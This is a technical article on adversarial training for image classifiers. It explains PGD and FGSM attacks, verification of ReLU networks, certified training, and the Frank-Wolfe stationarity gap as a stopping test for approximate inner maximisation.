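# Stationarity criteria for approximate inner maximisation in adversarial training

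## Adversarial training as two nested problems

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, resistant to inputs that someone has altered to cause mistakes. It searches for a small change to each training image that raises the model's error as much as possible, then fits the model to the changed images. The search is itself a hard optimisation problem, so practitioners run a fast approximate method for a few steps and stop. A stationarity criterion is a number, computed at the stopping point, that measures how much another small move could raise the error.

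Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give an example that many introductions use in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a photograph up or down by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, in a pattern computed from the classifier. No human viewer would notice the difference. The classifier, GoogLeNet, labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture with both labels.

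A linear model shows how small changes to pixel values can add up to a large change in a class score. The score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight raises it by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute weight. Each value changes by at most ε, but the change in the score grows with n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 0.03 and m = 0.01 the score rises by about 0.9. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

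### The objective

Write x⁰ for the clean input, y for its correct label, θ for the model's parameters and r = x − x⁰ for the perturbation. The perturbation set contains every input the adversary may use. Here it is usually

‖x − x⁰‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the ℓ∞ norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, so that the condition limits each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary limit is ε = 8/255: each colour value may move by 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of its range. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still treats this as the standard budget. Geometrically the set is a cube centred on x⁰, and most implementations also cut off values that are not valid colours. The cube is a convenience. What one would like to cover is every image that a person would take for the same picture, and nobody knows how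 to write that set down.

The model turns an input into one score z per class, and then turns the scores into probabilities p that sum to one. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class:

ℓ(θ, x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A model that puts 90% on the right class has a loss of about 0.11; at 1% the loss is about 4.6. Ordinary training lowers the average of this quantity over the clean data. Adversarial training lowers the average of its worst values, as in the form that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, use:

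min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max of ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) over all xᵢ with ‖xᵢ − xᵢ⁰‖∞ ≤ ε ],

with n now the number of training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the two levels the names that stuck. The inner maximisation holds θ fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, which is exactly what an attacker does. The outer minimisation adjusts θ to lower the loss at the inputs so found. The average of those worst losses is the robust loss.

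The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out that, because the maximum is inside the minimum, the adversary moves second, with full knowledge of the parameters. A low robust loss means that the loss is small at every allowed input, whatever algorithm an attacker might invent later. This holds for the true maximum, but finding it exactly takes too much computation for networks of useful size. In practice, each round of training runs an attack on a batch of images, treats the results as ordinary training examples and takes one step on θ.

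### FGSM and PGD

The usual attacks rely on the input gradient g, the vector of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients for training, computes it cheaply. For the cross-entropy loss it works out as

g = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the input and the sum runs over the wrong classes. A step along g pushes the correct class's score down and the other scores up. The whole vector shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches one, which will matter below.

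The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of the full permitted size:

x = x⁰ + ε·sign(g).

The FGSM step is the best possible move if the loss is linear across the whole cube. It is also exact for logistic regression, where the loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deeper models, FGSM only estimates the best move from the gradient at one point.

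Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α·sign(gᵏ)).

gᵏ is the gradient at xᵏ, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the cube to the nearest allowed value. The attack increases the loss, though the word "descent" comes from minimisation. Many users start from a random point in the cube instead of x⁰.

Two pixels suffice to show the difference. Let the clean values be 100 and 150 on the 0–255 scale, let ε = 8 and α = 5 on the same scale, and suppose the loss in the square around the clean input is

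ℓ = 1 + 0.03r₁ − 0.01r₂ + 0.005r₁r₂.

The gradient of the loss is (0.03 + 0.005r₂, −0.01 + 0.005r₁). At the clean input this is (0.03, −0.01), with signs plus and minus. FGSM therefore moves to (108, 142), where the loss is 1.00, no higher than at the start. PGD first moves to (105, 145) and recomputes the gradient, which is now (0.005, 0.015), so the sign for the second pixel has flipped. The next step leads to (110, 150). The first value exceeds its limit of 108, so the projection returns the point to (108, 150).

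| Input | r | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 0) | 1.00 |
| FGSM | (8, −8) | 1.00 |
| PGD, one step | (5, −5) | 1.075 |
| PGD, two steps | (8, 0) | 1.24 |
| Worst allowed | (8, 8) | 1.48 |

PGD would reach the worst allowed input in two more steps. Someone who stopped after the first two steps couldn't tell from the loss alone that it could reach 1.48.

### Local and global maxima

More steps do not always help. If PGD starts at r = (−7, −7) on the same toy loss, as it might with a random start, one step takes it to the corner (−8, −8), where the loss is 1.16. It stays there because every allowed move away from that corner initially lowers the loss. The corner is a local maximum, meaning that no nearby allowed input has a higher loss. The global maximum, which has the highest loss in the entire set, is at the opposite corner.

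The distinction would disappear if the loss were concave, because every local maximum of a concave function is global. A function is concave when its value midway between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. The toy loss is not concave, since its value midway between the two corners is 1.00 and the average of its values at the corners is 1.32. Neural network losses are not concave either. Most networks in this literature use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between those two states, each class score is a linear function of the image plus a constant, and the cross-entropy of such scores is convex, meaning that it curves upward or runs straight in every direction. Where units do switch, the loss surface has kinks that can bend it either way.

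Mądry and colleagues found that this does less harm in practice than one would expect. For several images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the cube and let each run continue until the loss levelled off. The runs ended at many distinct maxima, about as far apart as random points of the cube, and the loss dipped along the line between them. Yet the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. The evidence is good for the networks they tried and for what gradient methods can reach but, as they acknowledged, it cannot exclude an isolated, much higher maximum that none of the runs came near.

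### What a failed attack proves

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. The attack should always be named, because the result depends on it. If the attack finds an allowed input that the model gets wrong, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, either no such input exists or the attack missed it. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, just as the loss an attack reaches is a lower bound on the inner maximum. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while a defender has to show that none can work.

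For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the bound fell as the attack grew stronger. The same network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

They all come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the architecture and parameters and can compute g. A black-box attacker without that access must either query the model for its outputs or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they also fool the target. Examples built with seven-step PGD on an independently trained copy of the same network were much weaker, leaving the target with 64.2% accuracy.

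Since results depend so heavily on the attack, the field wanted a common one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, supplied AutoAttack, which combines four:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR, the same search on a loss that does not change when all scores grow by a common factor, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
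- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores and no gradient.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the combined attacks on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For all but one model, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

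One of those models, by Atzmon and colleagues, shows why a single attack is not enough. APGD-CE alone left its accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the clean 81.30%, while all four attacks together brought it to 40.22%. The model's scores were so large that p_y was almost exactly one, which made the gradient in the formula above so small that a computer rounds it to zero. When Croce and Hein divided all the scores by a constant, which alters no prediction, ordinary PGD began to work.

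This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients are useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference depended on gradient masking, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One symptom they listed is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, which should not happen because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Atzmon's model had this symptom, as Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut its accuracy to 47.99%.

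Robustness is now usually measured with AutoAttack. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on it, an ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.0% under attack at ε = 8/255, while the top-ranked model scores 93.68% clean and 73.71% under attack. Most defences score well below that. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the leaderboard's 98 adversarially trained models for this setting average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy.

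Even these figures are upper bounds. The second-ranked model on RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design lowers that to 73.10%. The drop is far larger for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that combines predictions from several noisy, rescaled copies of an image. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 61.8% with AutoAttack and about 11% with their own attacks. They used only 100 images, but a gap of fifty points is too large to be explained by the sample size. Their main method was to replace the defence's rule for combining predictions, which masked the gradients, with a plain average. They then tested the adversarial images this produced on the original model.

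A weak attack also harms training, and the harm may go unnoticed until later. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε fitted that narrow family of inputs and had no resistance to PGD, because the outer problem had been given the wrong inputs to learn from. Choosing a stronger attack requires some measure of strength, and the number of steps is a poor one. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off early, often at a lower loss than their own version reached. Wang and colleagues observed in 2019 that adversarial training lacked any quantitative test of how well the inner problem had been solved. They proposed using the stationarity gap, which is the largest first-order increase in loss still available inside the perturbation set from the point where the attack stopped.

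## Why the worst-case input is not computed exactly

Solving the inner maximisation exactly means finding an allowed input with the highest loss and proving that no other allowed input has a higher one. PGD sometimes finds such an input but never proves that its loss is the highest. Some algorithms do both and work well on small networks, but they are far too slow to use inside a training loop.

Most exact algorithms work with score margins instead of the loss. Let mᵢ = zᵢ − z_y be the amount by which the score of a wrong class i exceeds the score of the correct class y. The model misclassifies an input when some mᵢ is positive. Let M be the largest margin over all wrong classes and all allowed inputs. If M is negative, no allowed perturbation changes the label, and a program that establishes the sign of M is a verifier. In terms of margins, the cross-entropy loss is

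ℓ = log(1 + Σ exp(mᵢ)),

so with K classes the worst loss lies between log(1 + e^M) and log(1 + (K − 1)e^M). The two differ by at most log(K − 1), which is about 2.2 for ten classes and zero for two. For a two-class network, then, maximising the loss and computing M are the same problem.

### Why the problem is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed adversarial input quickly by running it through the network. But no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the size of the network. Such an algorithm would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

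The argument turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause hold. Give the network one input xⱼ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and represent "not" by 1 − xⱼ. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU unit computes

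c = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the c values of all n clauses. It reaches n when every clause holds. The inputs range over a cube with centre ½ and ε = ½, a perturbation set of the usual shape.

An input may also take values between 0 and 1, and these must be ruled out. With every xⱼ at ½, the three terms of each clause sum to 1.5 and every clause counts as true, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. Katz and colleagues added a term to exclude such inputs, but as printed it excludes none of them, because its value stays within the permitted range for every xⱼ from 0 to 1. The fix is to subtract from the output, for each variable, the distance from xⱼ to the nearer of 0 and 1, which is xⱼ − max(0, 2xⱼ − 1). The output can then reach n only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds, so maximising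 it exactly would solve 3-SAT.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest possible networks and implies little about any particular one. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers solved all 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

The scores are linear in the image only while no ReLU unit switches state, so a naive exact method has to consider every combination of states. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues still proved properties of 300-unit networks for aircraft collision avoidance, because their algorithm, Reluplex, splits a unit into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise.

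### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the whole verification problem in this form and gave it to a commercial solver. Linear layers fit as they are. A ReLU unit with input t and output h = max(t, 0) needs two numbers a < 0 < b that bound its input, a ≤ t ≤ b, and a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

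h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ b·s, h ≤ t − a(1 − s).

The second and fourth constraints force h = t when s = 1, and the first and third force h = 0 when s = 0.

The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that is fast to solve. Because this program permits more than the network can do, its maximum is at least as large as the true one. A negative maximum proves the image is robust. Otherwise the solver sets one switch to 0 and then to 1, solves both versions, and drops any version whose bound is no better than the best input found so far. It keeps splitting the remaining versions until none are left.

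A unit whose input cannot change sign within the perturbation set needs no binary variable, so the total number of units is a poor guide to the solve time. The largest network Tjeng and colleagues tested, a residual network for CIFAR-10, had 107,496 ReLU units, but only about 1,900 of them could change state for a typical image at ε = 8/255. The mean solve time was 15 seconds on eight processor cores, and 0.31% of the images reached the 1,200-second limit. The network misclassified 73% of the clean test images, which makes these results less impressive.

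The time exact maximisation takes depends more on how the network was trained than on its size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks, each with 4,804 units, at ε = 0.1. The network trained to have provable bounds had about 121 units that could change state and took 3.5 seconds on average, while the one trained on PGD examples had 546 and took 136 seconds. Exact maximisation is therefore slow on the kind of network that adversarial training produces. Across all eleven cases they timed, the means ranged from 3.5 to 312 seconds.

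### The cost inside a training loop

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a training run may pass over them 120 times, which makes six million inner problems. Solving them would take about 69 days at one second each, and almost three years at the residual network's 15 seconds each. Ten-step PGD adds ten gradient passes to each update of θ, so an update takes roughly eleven passes instead of the one needed in ordinary training.

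Parallel computing helps only within a batch. Several machines can solve the inner maximisation for different images at the same time, but the next batch cannot start until θ has been updated. Each update therefore takes as long as the hardest image in its batch.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and an annual competition tracks their progress. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of these. It bounds each unit's output above and below with linear functions, which a graphics processor can handle for many cases at once, and combines these bounds with branch and bound. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which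 two developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

For two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 image problems within 100 seconds each. The tool's developers proposed this benchmark and removed the cases that a simple bound could prove, so the result understates the tool's success on a random image. α,β-CROWN also settled all 18 problems for VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, but the time limit averaged 20 minutes per problem, and some of the problems let only a single pixel vary.

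For one of the competition's benchmarks, its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. The share for a single network ranged from 1.3% to 14.3%. Even at 1.3%, about four in five training batches of 128 images would contain at least one image that timed out, which would delay the whole update by more than a quarter of an hour.

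Those six networks were trained to be easy to verify, and the same verifier does much worse on adversarially trained ones. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network with PGD in five settings, from MNIST at ε = 0.1 to TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They ran the verifier on the first ten images in each setting, and it proved none of them robust within 1,000 seconds. Fifty images is a small sample, but AutoAttack had found no adversarial example for 33% to 99% of the test images in these settings, so many of the fifty were probably robust.

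Even if the worst-case input could be computed quickly, it might be better not to train on it from the first epoch, because very strong adversarial examples early in training can harm the final model.

### How far gradient attacks fall short

Exact methods are still useful as a benchmark because, on a network small enough to solve, they reveal what a gradient attack has missed. Tjeng and colleagues took four MNIST networks with the same 4,804-unit architecture, each trained for a different ε, and determined whether each test image had an adversarial example. They did the same for a 400-unit network trained on PGD examples.

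| Network | ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Share of vulnerable images PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,804 units, trained with provable bounds | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| Same architecture | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| Same architecture | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| Same architecture | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |
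| 400 units, trained with PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |

The last column leaves out images that the network gets wrong without any attack, since counting them would overstate PGD's success rate. At ε = 0.1, PGD finds nearly nine in ten of the remaining vulnerable images. At ε = 0.4, it finds fewer than six in ten, and the error measured with it is almost ten percentage points too low.

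Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. PGD from a single random start nearly always succeeded when that size was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the size approached ε. This makes sense geometrically, because if the nearest adversarial input lies close to the boundary of the cube, the adversarial region inside the cube is likely to be small, and few starting points lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that a network could therefore appear robust to PGD simply because most of its adversarial inputs lie just inside the limit.

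In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to find the smallest perturbation that moves an image to a chosen wrong label, accurate to 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They then measured how much larger the perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative gradient method, was. They tested ten MNIST digits with nine wrong labels each, on a tiny network with three layers of 24 hidden units.

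For the adversarially trained version, Reluplex finished on 81 of the 90 cases. The attack needed a perturbation of 0.211 on average, against a true minimum of 0.193. Averaged case by case, the true minimum was about 12% smaller than the attack's result. The average gap was also about 12% for the ordinary version, though Reluplex finished on only 38 of those cases. Carlini and colleagues took this as evidence that gradient attacks are close to optimal, and as a justification for training on them.

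Some misses were much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, and for one image, a handwritten 9, the difference ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target label. The gradient at the original image pointed away from the nearest adversarial input, so the attack settled on a worse local optimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a little towards the known solution, the attack found it. Random moves did not help much. Random restarts tend to reach similar final losses, but they can all miss the same better point.

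The same experiment contains the best evidence in favour of approximate maximisation. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both versions, adversarial training raised the average minimum perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Reluplex proves these minimums, so the gain on those cases holds against any attack, although the network was trained only against imperfect ones. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool, by 13% on average. Nobody can repeat the comparison on large networks, because exact minimum perturbations are not available for them.

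### Certified training

Adversarial training minimises the loss at whatever input the attack found, which is a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound. If that bound is low, the worst loss must be low too, so there is no need to search for the worst-case input.

Interval arithmetic gives the simplest upper bound on the worst loss. Each pixel value starts as an interval from x⁰ − ε to x⁰ + ε, and the calculation finds an interval for every unit, layer by layer. A weight of 2 on a value between −1 and 3 contributes between −2 and 6, while a weight of −2 contributes between −6 and 2. Adding the low ends and the high ends separately gives the interval for the next unit, and a ReLU replaces any negative end with zero. At the last layer, the low end of the correct class's score interval and the high ends of the others go into the cross-entropy formula.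 The result is the upper bound, and computing it takes little more computation than two ordinary passes through the network.

Interval arithmetic takes little computation because it ignores the dependencies between units. For example, suppose r lies between −1 and 1, and two units compute h₁ = max(r, 0) and h₂ = max(−r, 0). Their sum is |r|, which never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives each unit the range from 0 to 1 and therefore bounds the sum by 2, although the two units are never positive together. A linear relaxation bounds each ReLU above by a straight line, h₁ ≤ (1 + r)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − r)/2, and these bounds add up to 1, the true maximum. In a deep network, the overestimate from interval arithmetic grows from layer to layer.

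Melis and colleagues recount that training with the tighter bound, surprisingly, consistently produces worse networks. They cite two explanations from earlier work. Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to minimise. Mao and colleagues found that interval training changes the network until its interval bounds are tight, and that training on other bounds does not have this effect.

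The toy network illustrates the second explanation. If its two units have positive weights v₁ and v₂ in the sum, the interval bound is v₁ + v₂, while the true maximum is the larger of the two weights. Gradient descent on the interval bound lowers both weights at the same rate until the smaller one reaches zero. From then on the bound is exact, but the unit with zero weight no longer affects the output. This loss of units is also why networks trained purely on interval bounds have poor clean accuracy.

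Current methods therefore mix the two bounds. MTL-IBP, one of the simplest, minimises

(1 − λ)·(loss at the PGD input) + λ·(interval loss),

with λ between 0 and 1. For intermediate λ this is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on anything, so the proof has to come afterwards from a verifier. Melis and colleagues replaced the first term. In their method, AD-CERT, an adversarially trained network acts as a teacher, and the new network learns to give, on the perturbed image, the class probabilities that the teacher gives on the clean one. On TinyImageNet they varied λ from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Verified accuracy, the share of test images with both a correct label and a proof of robustness, rose at first as λ fell and then collapsed, while clean accuracy kept rising.

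The table sets pure interval training beside AD-CERT and the MTL-IBP networks from the 2026 competition.

| Data and ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
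| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals only | 48.51% | 35.28% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals only | 26.77% | 19.82% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, wider network | 41.89% | 28.35% | Ladner and colleagues |

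Verified accuracy is much higher on MNIST, where AD-CERT reaches 98.53% at ε = 0.1 and 93.98% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at the usual ε = 8/255, mixing in adversarial examples has barely raised verified accuracy. The best result Melis and colleagues list for this setting is 40.39%, from SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast the scores can change with the input.

Verified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, because an image counts as a failure if the verifier runs out of time on it. This can make two networks impossible to rank. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Ladner and colleagues also list a wider MTL-IBP network, with 60.28% verified accuracy compared with 66.04% for the standard one. The verifier timed out on 14.33% of the images for the wide network and 6.58% for the standard one. Their true worst-case accuracies could therefore be as high as 74.61% and 72.62%, so the wide network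 could be the better of the two.

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, AD-CERT's teacher and student share one architecture, so comparing them shows how much accuracy is lost when a network is trained to be verifiable. The adversarially trained teacher classifies 73.55% of clean images correctly and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier can prove practically none of them robust. The student classifies 53.69% and 36.69% correctly, and the verifier proves 35.84%. The student's worst-case accuracy is therefore known to within a percentage point, but its clean accuracy is about twenty points lower than the teacher's. The only evidence of the teacher's robustness comes from attacks that may have stopped too early.

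## The stationarity gap and how it is computed

When an attack stops, its user knows the loss it reached, the input's position in the cube and the gradient g at that position, but not the highest loss in the cube. A test of whether the attack stopped too early can therefore use only the position and the gradient.

### Why the gradient norm misleads

In a problem without constraints, the gradient must vanish at a maximum, so a short gradient suggests that the search is nearly finished. With a perturbation limit, the gradient can remain large at the maximum, because the best allowed input often lies on the boundary, where the loss is still rising towards inputs outside the limit. For example, if changing a single pixel by r gives a loss of 3r, and |r| ≤ 0.1, the best choice is r = 0.1, where the slope is 3, as it is everywhere else.

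Gradient length is a misleading stopping test on the two-pixel loss from the opening example, ℓ = 1 + 0.03r₁ − 0.01r₂ + 0.005r₁r₂ with ε = 8. The Euclidean length of the gradient, ‖g‖₂, is 0.032 at the clean input, 0.016 after one step of PGD and 0.076 at the worst allowed input, (8, 8). Someone who waited for a short gradient would stop after one step. The gradient vanishes only at (2, −6), a saddle point where the loss is 1.06, compared with a maximum of 1.48.

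### Definition and origin

To first order, moving from x to another allowed input x′ changes the loss by ⟨x′ − x, g⟩, which is each pixel's change times its slope, summed over the pixels. The stationarity gap is the largest such change available:

c(x) = max of ⟨x′ − x, g⟩ over all allowed x′.

The gap c(x) is never negative, because x′ = x is allowed and gives zero. The perturbation set is convex, so a small step from x towards any allowed x′ stays inside it. Therefore, c(x) = 0 exactly when no allowed direction raises the loss to first order, which is what it means for x to be a stationary point.

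Wang and colleagues named this quantity the First-Order Stationary Condition for constrained optimization, or FOSC, and took the idea from the Frank–Wolfe gap. Frank and Wolfe published their optimisation method in 1956, and Braun, Carderera and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Gradient Methods*, survey the large family of algorithms that grew out of it. Each step replaces the objective with its linear approximation at x, finds the allowed input v where that approximation is highest, and moves a fraction γ of the way there:

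x ← x + γ(v − x).

The new point lies between two allowed inputs, so the method needs no projection. The gap is ⟨v − x, g⟩, the first-order gain from going all the way to v, which the method already computes at every step.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) brought the Frank-Wolfe method and its gap to adversarial examples in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*. They adopted the gap because they considered the gradient norm no longer a proper criterion under constraints. Two of the four, Jinfeng Yi and Quanquan Gu, also worked on the FOSC paper a year later. For the cube, v is the corner x⁰ + ε·sign(g), so a single step from the clean input with γ = 1 is FGSM. Their attack also uses momentum, replacing g with a running average of past gradients.

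### How fast the gap shrinks

For a smooth loss there is a guarantee, and its proof is short. Call the loss L-smooth if its linear approximation at x is wrong by at most (L/2)‖x′ − x‖₂² at x′, and let D be the largest distance between two allowed inputs. A Frank–Wolfe step then raises the loss by at least

γc(x) − γ²LD²/2.

Let h be the difference between the maximum loss and the loss at the start. T steps together cannot raise the loss by more than h, so the average gap over those steps is at most h/(γT) + γLD²/2. The best constant step, γ = √(2h/(LD²T)), turns this into

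smallest gap in T steps ≤ √(2hLD²/T),

provided T is large enough for γ not to exceed 1. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, proved a rate of this order for step sizes that adapt to the gap, and *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023) describes it as optimal. Chen and colleagues extended it to momentum, at the price of a factor (3 − β)/(1 − β) under the root, where β is the weight on past gradients. At β = 0.9 the factor is 21, which makes the bound about 4.6 times weaker, even though they found that momentum speeds up the attack in practice.

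The guarantee is of limited use for image classifiers. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, D is about 3.5. With L = 1 and h = 1, both chosen only for illustration, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 2,400 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues found gaps below 0.1 for many examples after ten steps of PGD. The bound also applies only to the smallest gap over all steps, and the last gap may be larger because the gap can rise between steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that neural networks are not smooth in general, but cited evidence that batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, makes the loss smoother. The proof concerns Frank–Wolfe steps, so it gives no rate for PGD with sign steps.

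### The closed form

The definition contains a maximisation, but over a cube it takes one line to solve. Write x′ − x as (x′ − x⁰) − r. Only the bracket depends on x′, and each pixel can choose its own value, so the best choice for pixel i is a change of ε·sign(gᵢ), which contributes ε|gᵢ|. The result is

c(x) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨r, g⟩,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Since gᵢ = |gᵢ|·sign(gᵢ), the same number is also a sum over pixels:

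c(x) = Σ |gᵢ|(ε − rᵢ·sign(gᵢ)).

The bracket is the distance that pixel i can still move in the direction that increases the loss. It is zero when the pixel is already at the limit in that direction, ε at the clean value and 2ε at the opposite limit. A pixel therefore adds to the gap only if its gradient is nonzero and it can still move in that direction.

If ε = 0.1, g = (3, −1) and r = (0.1, 0.05), then ε‖g‖₁ = 0.4 and ⟨r, g⟩ = 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the gap is 0.15. The first pixel has the steeper slope but is already at its upper limit, so it contributes 3 × 0 = 0. The second pixel should go down because its slope is negative, but the attack has moved it up. It can still move down by 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, and its slope has magnitude 1, so it accounts for the entire gap.

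Computing the gap at a point requires the gradient g there and a few sums. PGD already computes g at every point it visits except the last, so tracking the gap throughout an attack requires at most one extra gradient pass.

If the perturbation limit applies to the Euclidean length of r instead, the allowed inputs form a ball and the best x′ − x⁰ points along the gradient:

c(x) = ε‖g‖₂ − ⟨r, g⟩.

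For the same g and ε, the r above has length 0.112 and would lie outside the ball. With r = (0.08, 0.06), which is on the boundary, the gap is 0.316 − 0.18 = 0.136. This version of the gap can't be split into a separate term for each pixel, because in a ball, how far one pixel can move depends on how far the others have moved. At the clean input the gap is ε‖g‖₂, a constant times the gradient norm, which explains why the norm is a reasonable test as long as the boundary has no effect.

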